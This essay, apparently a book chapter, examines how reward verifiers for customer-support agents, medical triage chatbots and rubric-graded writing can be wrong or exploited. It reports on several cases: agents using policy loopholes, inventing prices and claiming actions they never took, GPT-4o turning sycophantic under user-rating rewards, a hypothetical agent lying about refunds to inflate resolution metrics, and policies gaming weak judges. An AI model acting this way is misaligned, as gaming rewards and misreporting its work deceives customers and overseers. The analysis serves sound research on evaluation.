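Sierra's newest benchmark, *Hyper-𝜏-bench*, has a model build a customer support agent. The model has to work out a simulated company's requirements by reading its files and questioning a simulated client. Claude Opus 5 working alone built agents that passed 23.9% of the hidden tests, while the same class of model working with a well-informed engineer reached 82.2%. On some tasks, 20 to 25 of the requirements were known only to the client, but the models asked at most four questions. A developer turning a real company's rules into a reward faces the same difficulty, because the company may not have written them all down.

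### A permitted route to a forbidden change

Even written rules can leave it unclear whether an action is allowed. tau-bench's airline rules forbid changing the flights on a basic economy ticket, but they let any customer pay to move to a higher cabin. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic describes how the model upgraded a customer to economy and then changed the flights, because the ticket was no longer basic economy. The correct response in the answer key was a refusal, so the benchmark marked this as a failure.

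The answer key can be defended. The airline presumably wants its cheapest tickets to be inflexible, and the model sometimes suggested moving the customer back to basic economy afterwards, which would leave her with what the rule forbids, a basic economy ticket with changed flights. But if she isn't moved back, she has paid for a ticket that allows changes, and a helpful human agent might well have suggested the same thing.

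The answer key can't settle the question because it contains both answers. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) compares two tasks that depend on the same clause. The key for one required the agent to upgrade the ticket and then change the flights, while the key for the other required it to refuse. The third version of the benchmark kept both answers and changed the customers' behavior, so that one now asks for the upgrade and the other refuses to upgrade under any circumstances. Sierra changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks in that release but left the airline's rules as they were.

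So neither the rules nor the grader specified what the airline wanted. Cao suggests adding one sentence that tells agents not to propose an upgrade as a way around the restriction unless the customer asks for it. Anthropic found that the model stopped using the workaround when the rules stated explicitly that they were meant to prevent changes by any route. The wording is easy to fix once the company has decided what it wants.

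Unclear rules can also distort comparisons between models. On the original airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored about 70%. On a version that Anthropic had corrected for loopholes and other faults, Opus scored 87.8% and Sonnet scored 77.4%.

In another of Cao's cases, a customer complains about a delayed flight. The rules let the agent offer a certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". The original answer key expected a $150 certificate and no change to the booking. In one attempt, GPT-5 read the change as a precondition, so it changed the flights and issued a $150 certificate. It failed because the flights no longer matched the key. All 12 attempts by three models failed. The revised key expects no certificate. A model training on the original task could have earned the reward only by issuing a certificate without changing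 the booking, which the revised task forbids.

Cao also found two ambiguities in the online shop's rules, but neither affected a score. Once an agent has modified an order, the shop's software rejects any further change, however the agent interprets the rules. The airline's software does not check whether a customer qualifies for a cancellation or compensation, so the agent has to decide. If the tools enforce a rule, the reward no longer has to cover it, although this is harder to do for rules as intricate as the airline's.

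### What a correct record leaves out

An agent can leave the right record and still treat the customer badly. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) had GPT-5 check transcripts of tau-bench runs for six things: whether the agent followed the company's rules, described them correctly, reported data accurately, did what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes, and answered the customer's questions. The paper then counted only the successes that passed all six checks.

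| Agent | Shop: success | Shop: success with all checks passed | Airline: success | Airline: success with all checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Mistral scores higher than Kimi on the shop tasks under the benchmark's own scoring, but lower when the conversation is also graded. Mistral often invented prices, confirmation numbers and flight details. After a customer confirmed an action, GPT-5 sometimes promised to carry it out but never did.

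The researchers read all 131 successful airline runs that the judge had rejected and agreed with it on about 94% to 95% of them. They did not read the successful runs it had passed in the same way, so the true number of violations may be higher. On the other hand, the judge rejects a run for slightly misstating a rule just as it does for inventing a refund, and a company would not treat those errors alike.

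Replacing the database check with a judge model that reads the conversation can let rule violations through. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested such a judge on 2,160 conversations from the second version's airline and shop tasks. The judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of them but agreed with the benchmark's score on only 56.2%. Human annotators confirmed 11 conversations in which the agent had made a change that the rules forbade, and the judge passed at least 10 of them. In one, the agent cancelled a booking it should have left alone, but the conversation was polite and smooth throughout.

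A stronger judge still passed 6 of the 11. With the company rules in its prompt, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations. A one-line program caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one had happened. That result is nearly true by definition, and the program needs the answer key to know whether a change was due, but it shows how much the judge's verdict depends on how the conversation reads. Without additional safeguards, agents made forbidden changes in 19.3% of airline conversations and 0.8% of shop conversations, which fits Cao's account of the shop's stricter software.

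A database check and a judge each miss errors that the other could catch, so a developer might require the agent to pass both. The policy could then exploit the judge's weaknesses, as policies have in mathematics. Scoring tone or helpfulness against a rubric has the same drawback. But a program can check some of the conversation without a judge, as long as the agent has to make the relevant statements in a fixed form. It can compare "I have cancelled your flight" with the log of tool calls, and a quoted price with the database.

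The simulated customer is another source of error. Cao and colleagues found that it sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never acted, and some of these runs counted as successes by accident. *Lost in Simulation* argues that simulated customers are unreliable stand-ins for real ones. A policy trained on thousands of conversations with them may learn to satisfy them instead of helping real people, because they are in effect part of the verifier.

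### Training on incomplete rules

Company rules change, and a program that checks them can fall out of date. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, the study in which models explain an automatic gate's decisions, measured how an outdated checker affects training. The gate uses rules from a different domain, access control, to allow or block requests, such as an AI agent's attempt to use a tool. Each request has ten properties, including the user's role and the tool involved, so there are 124,416 possible combinations. A program can check them all to find exactly which properties determined each decision.

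Under the exact reward, an explanation scored well if it cited the properties that mattered and no others. The researchers then degraded this reward in seven ways and trained a model on each version for 150 steps, using the exact program to track the true score. The model scored 0.731 before training. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs.

| What the verifier did | True score after training |
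|---|---|
| Checked the explanation exactly | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Used an outdated rule set with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Could not tell some similar properties apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Had a language model identify the cited properties | 0.865 |
| Checked only the word "allow" or "block" | 0.714 |
| Required the relevant properties but ignored extra ones | 0.692 |
| Checked only that the cited properties were enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
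| Misread each property 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |

Leaving out the most influential rule changed the decision for 10.1% of all combinations, yet training with a rule missing did no measurable harm. GRPO compares outputs within a group, so a verifier's wrong scores need not harm training if they still rank the outputs correctly. Before training, the researchers measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. The outdated rule set did so in 4.2% of pairs, the check for sufficient properties in 20.8%, and the check of the decision alone in 50.4%, which is no better than chance.

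The model learned to pad its explanations when trained with the two verifiers that ignored extra properties. One late explanation cited eight properties when three had decided the case. tau-bench's text check encourages the same padding in support agents, since an agent can be sure of including the required rule by reciting all of them.

Outdated refund rules could still do harm in customer support, because the model in this experiment only explained decisions, and a support agent has to make them. Suppose the company has stopped giving refunds after 30 days but the verifier still uses the old rule. For every late request, the verifier would rank an improper refund above a correct refusal, and the agent could learn to approve all late requests. The average score might hardly move, since other requests are unaffected. The size of the effects is also uncertain. In a repeat of the experiment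 with different software and models, the check for sufficient properties lowered the true score by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally, and the outdated rules again did no harm.

### Rewards that come from customers

Real customers know some of what the database omits, so companies often judge support by customer ratings, repeat contacts, or whether the problem was "resolved". Any of these could serve as a training reward.

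Customer ratings are least reliable as a reward when customers ask for something the company's rules forbid. A customer who asks for a forbidden refund will probably rate an improper refund above a correct refusal. On such requests, *J*, which measures how well a verifier separates right from wrong outputs, is negative, so training on the ratings would push the agent towards breaking the rules. Ratings can also reward an agent for falsely saying that a refund is coming, because customers usually give the rating before they find out whether the money arrives.

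Rewarding a model for users' approval can encourage it to flatter them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed doubtful ideas and plans, and it began withdrawing the update within days. That May, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping such behaviour in check. OpenAI had changed several other things at the same time, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the ratings.

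Before release, users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for flattery and released the model anyway. The trial relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to detecting flattery.

Rewarding an agent when customers don't come back doesn't require asking their opinion, but it counts customers who give up as successes. Suppose an agent solves the problems of 600 out of 1,000 customers, and the company counts a case as resolved if the customer doesn't contact it again within a week. If 10% of the 600 write again about something else, the other 540 count as resolved. If 40% of the remaining 400 customers give up, another 160 cases count as resolved. The company reports 700 resolved cases, and 160 of the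 700 rewards (23%) went to failures.

The agent could exploit this error by telling each of the 400 that a refund will arrive within 30 days, without issuing one. If none of them writes again within the week, the company reports 940 resolved cases, although the agent has helped no more customers than before. The agent would be rewarded every time it misled a customer but only nine times in ten when it solved the problem, so training would favour lying. Waiting two months before counting would expose this particular lie, but each reward would arrive two months late.

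A vendor may count a query as "resolved" whenever the customer leaves without asking for a person. The resolution rate is more informative when the agent hasn't been trained to raise it. Bacudo (2026), in *Backbase banking AI beats GPT-4.1 in live deployment*, reports a seven-month study at a large US financial institution by Backbase, a banking software company. In a sample of 3,297 interactions, the resolution rate of Backbase's model was 7.1 percentage points higher than GPT-4.1's. Backbase had trained its model to refuse when the available evidence didn't support an answer, and used the resolution rate only to compare the two models. Backbase was studying its own product, and the study can't show what would happen if resolution became the reward.

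Companies can check outcomes that are harder for an agent to influence, such as whether the refund reached the customer's account and whether the customer later disputed the charge with their bank. These results arrive too late for most training runs, but a company could collect them in a limited trial before deploying the agent to all its customers.

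## Medical triage

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Nurses do it at the entrance to an emergency department, and a chatbot does it when someone with chest pain asks whether to wait until morning. It differs from diagnosis, which identifies the disease. A patient struggling to breathe needs help before anyone knows the cause, and someone diagnosed with arthritis may be able to wait for weeks.

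Doctors can often confirm a diagnosis later with a scan, a biopsy or a blood test, so a benchmark can include the right answer. No test can confirm how urgent a case was, because urgency depends on what would have happened without care, which nobody finds out once doctors treat the patient, and on how much risk people will accept.

### Diagnosing published cases

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, shows how much a developer can do with a reference answer. It prompts a language model to act as a panel of five doctors, including one who argues against the leading diagnosis and one who vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the final diagnosis for each.

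The system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A second model, the gatekeeper, holds the case file and reveals a finding only when the system asks for it. A judge model compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, meaning that the diagnosis gets the core disease right and treatment would hardly change.

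The benchmark needs a judge because doctors describe the same disease in different words. Physicians graded 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with the judge on five, four of which the judge had graded too strictly. That is good agreement, but Microsoft built MAI-DxO by prompting existing models and never trained a policy against this judge, so we don't know whether a trained policy would learn to exploit it.

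In results published in *Science* in October 2026, MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the complex journal cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. The physicians worked alone, although a hospital would normally refer the complex cases to specialists.

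A reward based on the journal's cases would leave out much of a doctor's work. None of the patients is healthy, so the cases can't show how often a system diagnoses disease in healthy people, and a policy trained on them could learn to suspect a rare disease in everyone. Tests also do no harm in a simulation. When the system orders one that the file doesn't mention, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. A reward for accuracy alone would also give almost the same score to two systems in the 2025 study that spent very different amounts on tests and visits. OpenAI's o3 model working alone got 78.6% of the cases right and spent $7,850 per case, while a version of MAI-DxO got 79.9% right and spent $2,397.

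The simulation doesn't measure whether patients get better either. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO and physicians will assess the same patients independently.

### How much risk justifies a trip to hospital

Even a perfect diagnostician would need something more to do triage. Suppose a patient has a probability *p* of being in an emergency. Let *C*_over be the cost of sending someone to hospital needlessly and *C*_under the cost of missing an emergency. Sending the patient costs (1 − *p*) × *C*_over on average, and keeping the patient at home costs *p* × *C*_under. Sending is therefore the better choice when

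$$p > \frac{C_{\text{over}}}{C_{\text{over}} + C_{\text{under}}}$$

If a missed emergency is 50 times as bad as a needless visit, a patient should go to hospital when the risk of an emergency is above 1/51, or about 2%. If it is 10 times as bad, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. A patient with a 5% risk should go to hospital under the first ratio and stay at home under the second, so two doctors could agree on every medical fact about this patient and still give opposite labels. Sending 100 such patients to hospital would mean 95 needless visits to catch five emergencies, and doctors can't decide from medical knowledge alone whether that tradeoff is worthwhile.

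Most people would agree that sending a patient to care too late is worse than sending one too early. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, note that the delay can be fatal, while sending a patient too early mainly uses up medical services. How much worse the delay is may depend on the circumstances, since a needless visit does more harm when the emergency department is full and other patients have to wait longer.

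Any training reward for triage sets a ratio between the penalty for missing an emergency and the penalty for sending a patient to emergency care unnecessarily, whether or not the developer chose that ratio. Suppose the verifier checks the advice against whether the patient turned out to have an emergency, and gives 1 for the right advice and 0 for the wrong advice. Both errors are penalized equally, so the policy maximizes its expected reward by sending patients to emergency care only when their risk is above 50%. It therefore tells a patient with a 5% risk to stay at home.

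Standard GRPO cancels the difference between a penalty of 50 for a missed emergency and a penalty of 1 for a needless visit. The algorithm compares outputs for one patient at a time, and that patient either had an emergency or didn't, so all the wrong outputs get the same penalty. If 4 of 16 outputs miss an emergency, their rewards are −50 and the others' are 0. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the wrong outputs get an advantage of −1.73 and the right ones +0.58. With a penalty of 1, the advantages are the same. A developer can keep the 50-to-1 ratio by leaving out the division or by training on emergencies more often.

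### Agreement with clinicians

A developer could avoid choosing a ratio by rewarding the policy for matching a clinician's answer. The clinician's view of the risks then determines the label.

Emergency departments already use standard scales for this judgement. The Emergency Severity Index has five levels, and staff sort the sickest patients by severity and the rest by how many hospital resources they will probably need. In *Nurses' accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, 69 nurses in four Swiss hospitals rated the same 30 written cases, and their agreement was 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. In *Accuracy of the Emergency Department Triage System using the Emergency Severity Index*, agreement between nurses and a physician was 0.70 on a similar measure.

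These figures look high partly because such measures give credit for near misses. *Reliability of Canadian Emergency Department Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS)* describes a study of ten nurses in Saudi Arabia who used a different five-level scale. Agreement between senior and junior nurses was 0.77 with credit for near misses and 0.63 without. On individual levels, the nurses agreed only 52% to 61% of the time. A reward that required an exact match with one nurse would therefore reject many answers another nurse would have given.

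If the disagreements are random, they should mostly slow training, as random errors did in the experiments on Python problems. An error that the nurses share would do more damage. If the nurses at one hospital routinely underrate abdominal pain in older patients, they will agree closely with one another, and the policy will learn to underrate it too.

Clinicians who work closely together may also agree more than the profession as a whole. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' study of ChatGPT Health, three of the researchers labelled 60 written cases and reached an agreement of 0.90. They worked from guidelines that one of them had compiled, and for half the cases they accepted two neighbouring levels of urgency. For *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues later asked another physician about 15 model responses to these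 cases. The physician's own judgement of the urgency fell within the accepted range for only six. The 15 were the most contested responses in a sample already chosen to be difficult, so 6 in 15 isn't a general rate of agreement. But a policy trained on the original labels would have learned some judgements that another competent doctor rejects.

### What happened to the patient

Hospital records seem more objective than a clinician's opinion. A developer could use them to reward the policy for sending patients to the hospital if they later turned out to be seriously ill, and for keeping the others at home.

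Some of these outcomes take a long time to appear. A heart attack usually becomes obvious within hours, but a missed cancer may take months. Emergencies are also rare among people who ask a chatbot about their health. If one user in 500 has an emergency, a model that tells everyone to stay at home is right 99.8% of the time. A trial with 10,000 users would include only about 20 emergencies, too few to distinguish a model that misses five from one that misses eight.

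Treatment causes a deeper problem because it changes the outcome the developer wants to use as a label. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 5% risk of becoming seriously ill at home, and a cautious hospital sees them all. Treatment prevents serious illness in 40 of the 50 who would otherwise have developed it, so the records show ten bad outcomes, or 1%, and would show even fewer if the treatment were better. A model trained on these records will estimate such patients' risk as below the 2% threshold and keep the next 1,000 at home, where 50 of them will become seriously ill.

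The records also depend on whether patients follow the advice. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* includes a study in which 53% of the patients whom an AI tool had classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. The visit data don't show whether the tool was too cautious or the patients ignored good advice.

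The tools in the reviewed studies gave advice that was not urgent enough in 2% to 17.2% of assessments. The lowest figure may reflect a stricter definition that counted only potentially harmful errors. No study reported a serious adverse event caused by AI triage, but the samples behind those rates ranged from 126 to 877 assessments, so they could easily have missed a harm that occurs once in a thousand assessments.

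A developer can reduce the treatment problem by using a measurement that doctors take before treatment. In diabetic ketoacidosis, for example, a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic, and a blood test on arrival shows this even if the patient later recovers. But the hospital tests only the patients who come in. To learn about the others, it would have to examine a random sample of the people the model advised to stay at home.

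### Points from a physician's rubric

OpenAI's HealthBench uses a rubric instead of a single label. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and physicians wrote criteria for judging a model's reply to each one. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each criterion has a positive or negative number of points. A judge model, GPT-4.1, normally decides which criteria a reply meets.

HealthBench's developers tested their judge, GPT-4.1, by comparing its grades with those of physicians on 29,511 replies, using 34 criteria that many conversations share. They measured agreement by macro-F1, which averages how well a grader identifies the criteria that a reply meets and those it doesn't. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, on a scale where a perfect grader scores 1 and a coin toss scores at most 0.5. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI summaries, repeated the test on 3,000 of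 the replies and got 0.707.

The physicians gave 60,896 grades, or about two per reply. When two physicians disagree about a reply, no grader can match both, so some of the gap between 0.71 and 1 comes from disagreement among the physicians, not from GPT-4.1. The close match between the two tests shows that GPT-4.1 grades consistently on these data, but not that its grades are correct.

A rubric can cover what a triage label omits, such as whether the reply explained which symptoms to watch for. But adding up points can hide a dangerous error. Suppose a rubric has 40 points, with 8 for telling the patient to go to hospital now. A clear, kind and well-informed reply that tells the patient to wait until Monday could still earn 32 points, or 80%. In setting the points, the physician again chooses how bad a missed emergency is, this time compared with a poor explanation.

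Rubrics can also encourage a policy to hedge. Of the 41,180 HealthBench criteria that *Does the Citation Matter?* used, about 70% describe content that a reply should include, and the rest describe content to avoid. A policy could try to satisfy several of the first kind at once by replying "Rest at home, see your doctor this week, and go to hospital if it gets worse." To prevent this, the criterion on urgency has to specify the main recommendation, and the judge has to identify it correctly. Judges had difficulty identifying it in a test of chatbot advice.

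### ChatGPT Health and four emergency cases

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for questions about health, in January 2026. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it within days. They wrote 30 scenarios, each in one version with only symptoms and history and another that added test results or examination findings. They then varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms. This produced 960 prompts, and for each one ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels:

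- **A:** monitor the problem at home
- **B:** see a doctor within weeks
- **C:** see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- **D:** go to the emergency department now

When the physicians accepted only level D, ChatGPT Health chose a lower level in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%), an error called under-triage. When only level A was right, it chose a higher level in 83 of 128 responses (64.8%), which is over-triage, but it never sent these patients to the emergency department.

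The first figure became a headline, but the 64 responses came from only four written cases, which described ketoacidosis and a severe asthma attack, each with and without test results. The asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses. The study is good evidence that the model could miss an emergency that was still developing, but it can't show how often the model misses emergencies in general.

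OpenAI replied that the study did not represent how people use ChatGPT, according to Michigan Public's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). Healthcare Brew (2026) quotes the company's launch statement that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". That disclaimer doesn't address the criticism, since people who feel ill will ask ChatGPT about their symptoms anyway.

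Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the point about realistic use. They gave six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the same cases without the variations in race, sex and so on. Some prompts used the original wording, and others were rewritten to read like a patient's message. The models answered either with a letter or in free text, and two judge models converted the free text into a letter.

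| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage on the four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with an explanation | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Patient's message | Free text | 50.0% |
| Patient's message | Letter only | 20.8% |

Much of the difference comes from how the judges read conditional advice. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The judges had instructions to score the main recommendation, so they often marked this as level C. But one judge scored 3 of the 12 responses to this case as level D, and the other scored 6 that way.

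This supports part of OpenAI's reply. Across all the cases, about 60% of the free-text answers gave advice that depended on something the patient had yet to check or report, and the patient can't reply in a single-prompt test. But the experiment doesn't show that the models give safe advice. Each format produced new responses, so the advice may have changed along with its score. The researchers also did not test ChatGPT Health, or any model in a full conversation. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect worse results with real users, because people leave out symptoms and misapply advice.

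The answer format is part of the verifier because it can change what a model recommends. In a separate experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care for an asthma patient in none of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. Training a model to choose the right letter might therefore not improve the written advice that patients read.

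### Other tests of chatbots

Studies with more varied cases have found lower rates of under-triage, but the rates still differ widely between models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers 150 responses from each model to questions about breathing problems. *Large language models for late-life depression* covers 90 responses from each model.

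| Subject | Model | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing problems | ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| Breathing problems | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| Breathing problems | Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 7.3% |
| Depression in old age | ChatGPT | 10.0% | 7.8% |
| Depression in old age | Gemini | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| Depression in old age | Doubao | 22.2% | 11.1% |

The models differ more in under-triage, the more serious error, than in over-triage, so a score that counts both errors equally would understate how much safer the best model is. The error rates depend on which patients the test includes. Among high-risk patients with breathing problems, under-triage rose to 8%, 16% and 22% for the three models.

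Chatbots do well on classic emergencies, as ChatGPT Health did. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five emergency cases to hospital. NHS 111, the British health service's rule-based online symptom checker, referred one of them, a sudden eye disorder that can cause blindness, for a phone call with a nurse. Both chatbots were too cautious about a kidney infection. Five cases are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they suggest that rules written by experts can also miss an emergency.

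### Starting with acne

A regulator could first let an AI system make medical decisions where mistakes do limited harm. For example, it might allow the AI to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the AI's decisions for the next 400 after they were made, and then check a weekly sample.

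The restrictions make the AI's decisions easier to check. A physician can compare each prescription with a short list of options, and a wrong cream is unlikely to be fatal. But the early stages can detect only fairly common mistakes. If the AI made a serious error in 3% of cases, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in the first 100 patients. Even after 500 patients without a serious error, the true rate could be around 0.6%, which may be acceptable for acne but not for chest pain.

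The physicians' decisions could also become training labels, although a physician who sees the AI's choice first may be inclined to approve it. Microsoft's planned hospital study avoids this by having physicians assess the patients independently.

### Which parts of triage a program could reward

A program can reward the right level of urgency where guidelines leave no real choice. These cases include textbook emergencies such as stroke, clearly harmless complaints, and measurements that cross an agreed limit. The training set needs harmless complaints as well as emergencies, because a policy trained only on emergencies can earn every reward by sending everyone to hospital. ChatGPT Health made no errors on the textbook emergencies in the test, so a stronger model might learn little from them. A model would have learned more from the asthma case, but doctors disagree about its label.

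For borderline cases, a program could accept any triage level within a range that several clinicians consider safe. This would penalise dangerous advice without requiring a single answer. However, the policy could choose any level in the range, and training on other cases might unintentionally determine which one it favours. Where both C and D were acceptable, ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent option 72.7% of the time.

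A program can detect some faults by comparing a model's responses to two versions of the same case, even if nobody knows the right level of urgency. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote a case about a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health displayed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 responses to the version with only symptoms. When the case also included normal laboratory results, the banner appeared in none of 16 responses, although such results don't make a suicidal patient safer. A program could withhold the reward whenever an irrelevant detail like this changes the response. It would also need to check that the banner appears, since a model that never displays it would pass the comparison.

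A program could also check whether the policy gathers the facts it needs. A simulated patient with a fixed case file, like Microsoft's gatekeeper, would reveal a glucose reading only if the policy asked for it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend scripting the patient's answers in advance so that a second model doesn't have to generate them. Clinicians would have to decide which questions matter in each case. The reward would also need a penalty for each question asked, because the policy could otherwise learn to ask every question in every case.

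Where the right decision depends on how people weigh the two errors, a developer could reward a risk estimate instead of a decision. Let *q* be the policy's estimate of the probability of an emergency, and let *y* be 1 if there was one and 0 if not. The reward

$$R = -(q - y)^2$$

is highest on average when *q* equals the true risk. For the patient with a 5% risk, the policy does best by answering 5%, and a hospital can then apply a threshold of 2% or 9% as it sees fit. This takes the value choice out of the reward, but it still requires outcomes that treatment hasn't altered, and a great many of them to distinguish a risk of 2% from one of 5%.

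Current chatbots' stated confidence is a poor substitute for such estimates. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 95.6% of the chatbots' confidence ratings were "high", including the ratings for all 23 emergencies that they had rated as less urgent.

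## Open-ended work scored by rubrics

HealthBench's developers use physicians' rubrics to grade finished models. A developer can also use rubric scores as a training reward, which extends RLVR to essays, advice and research reports that no answer key could cover. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Rubrics as Rewards*, and three of them later helped document its failures.

### From criteria to a reward

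Suppose a prompt asks for a short essay on why the French Revolution began in 1789. An expert or a language model first writes criteria for that prompt and gives each one a weight.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Describes the crown's debt crisis and explains why it could not simply raise taxes | +5 |
| Discusses the bad harvest of 1788 | +3 |
| States its main argument in the first paragraph | +2 |
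| Pads the essay with later events | −2 |

The policy then writes a group of essays. A judge model reads each one and decides, for every criterion *k*, whether the essay meets it (*g*ₖ = 1) or not (*g*ₖ = 0). A program combines the verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1. In the version that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe, an essay earns points for meeting criteria with a positive weight *w*ₖ and for avoiding those with a negative one:

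$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

If an essay covers the debt crisis fully, opens with its argument and avoids padding, but never mentions the harvest, it scores (5 + 2 + 2)/12 = 0.75. GRPO then compares the scores of the essays in the group as usual.

Training on rubric-based rewards can produce large gains. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) had experts write 10 to 40 criteria for each of 1,000 prompts, most of them about business writing or scheduling. After training on about 900 of these prompts, Qwen3-4B met 73.4% of the criteria on the held-out prompts, up from 57.9%. A model about 60 times its size met 73.9% without this training.

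A judge model also graded the held-out answers, so part of that gain could come from the trained model learning to please judges. Results on other teams' benchmarks are better evidence. The trained model's score rose from 28.2% to 36.6% on one test of instruction following and from 41.1% to 51.2% on another. In a separate experiment, a larger model trained on rubric rewards in a simulated company improved from 68.7% to 76.1% on the retail tasks in tau-bench's second version, which are scored on the final state of the database. The Qwen result comes from a single training run. The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells expert-written data.

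### Faulty rubrics and faulty judging

An essay could meet every positive criterion in the table, avoid padding, and still claim that Napoleon led the attack on the Bastille. A perfect judge would give it 1.0 because no criterion covers false statements. This is a fault in the rubric, so more careful judging can't correct it.

A rubric can also misstate what the user wants. Mehta and colleagues describe a user who asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article they are reading in Spanish. A rubric based only on the request would reward lists of beginners' vocabulary.

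An essay might describe the crown's debts without explaining why the crown couldn't raise taxes. It also opens with its argument, avoids padding and leaves out the harvest. The debt criterion requires both the description and the explanation, so the correct reward is (2 + 2)/12 = 0.33. The rubric is sound, but a judge that misapplies it by looking only for the topic awards the five points anyway, which raises the reward to 0.75. If the other seven essays in the group score 0.33, this one gets an advantage of +2.65 because of the judge's error.

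Narrow criteria are easier for the judge to apply, but they cover less. The developer could add the broader criterion "contains no false statements", but the judge would then have to check every sentence, which is much harder than finding a mention of the harvest.

In Mehta and colleagues' work, experts test each criterion on the judge before training. They grade a response by hand and check that the judge's verdict matches. Then they edit the response so that the verdict should change, and check that it does. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge flagged the words "his heart". After the expert specified that alliteration meant repeated stressed consonants at the start of words, the judge gave the right verdict on both passing and failing versions.

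### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues measured both faults. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each domain, they trained one copy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs more to run. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the same answers against the same rubrics but did not affect the training, so any gap between the panel's score and the training reward must come from the judging.

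Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. They also had frontier models use a seven-point scale to rate answers from before and after training, without seeing the rubric.

| Domain and training judge | Verdicts matching the panel's before training | New credits the panel rejected | Growth in answer length | Change in overall quality, rated without the rubric |
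|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% | 4.1 times | −2.26 |
| Medical, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no trend | 2.8 times | −0.95 |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% | 2.4 times | −1.65 |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no trend | 1.6 times | −0.31 |

With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. The medical model's score on HealthBench peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. With GPT-OSS-120B as judge, the panel's score followed the reward closely. A larger policy didn't help. Under GPT-4o-mini, rejected credits rose by about the same amount for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

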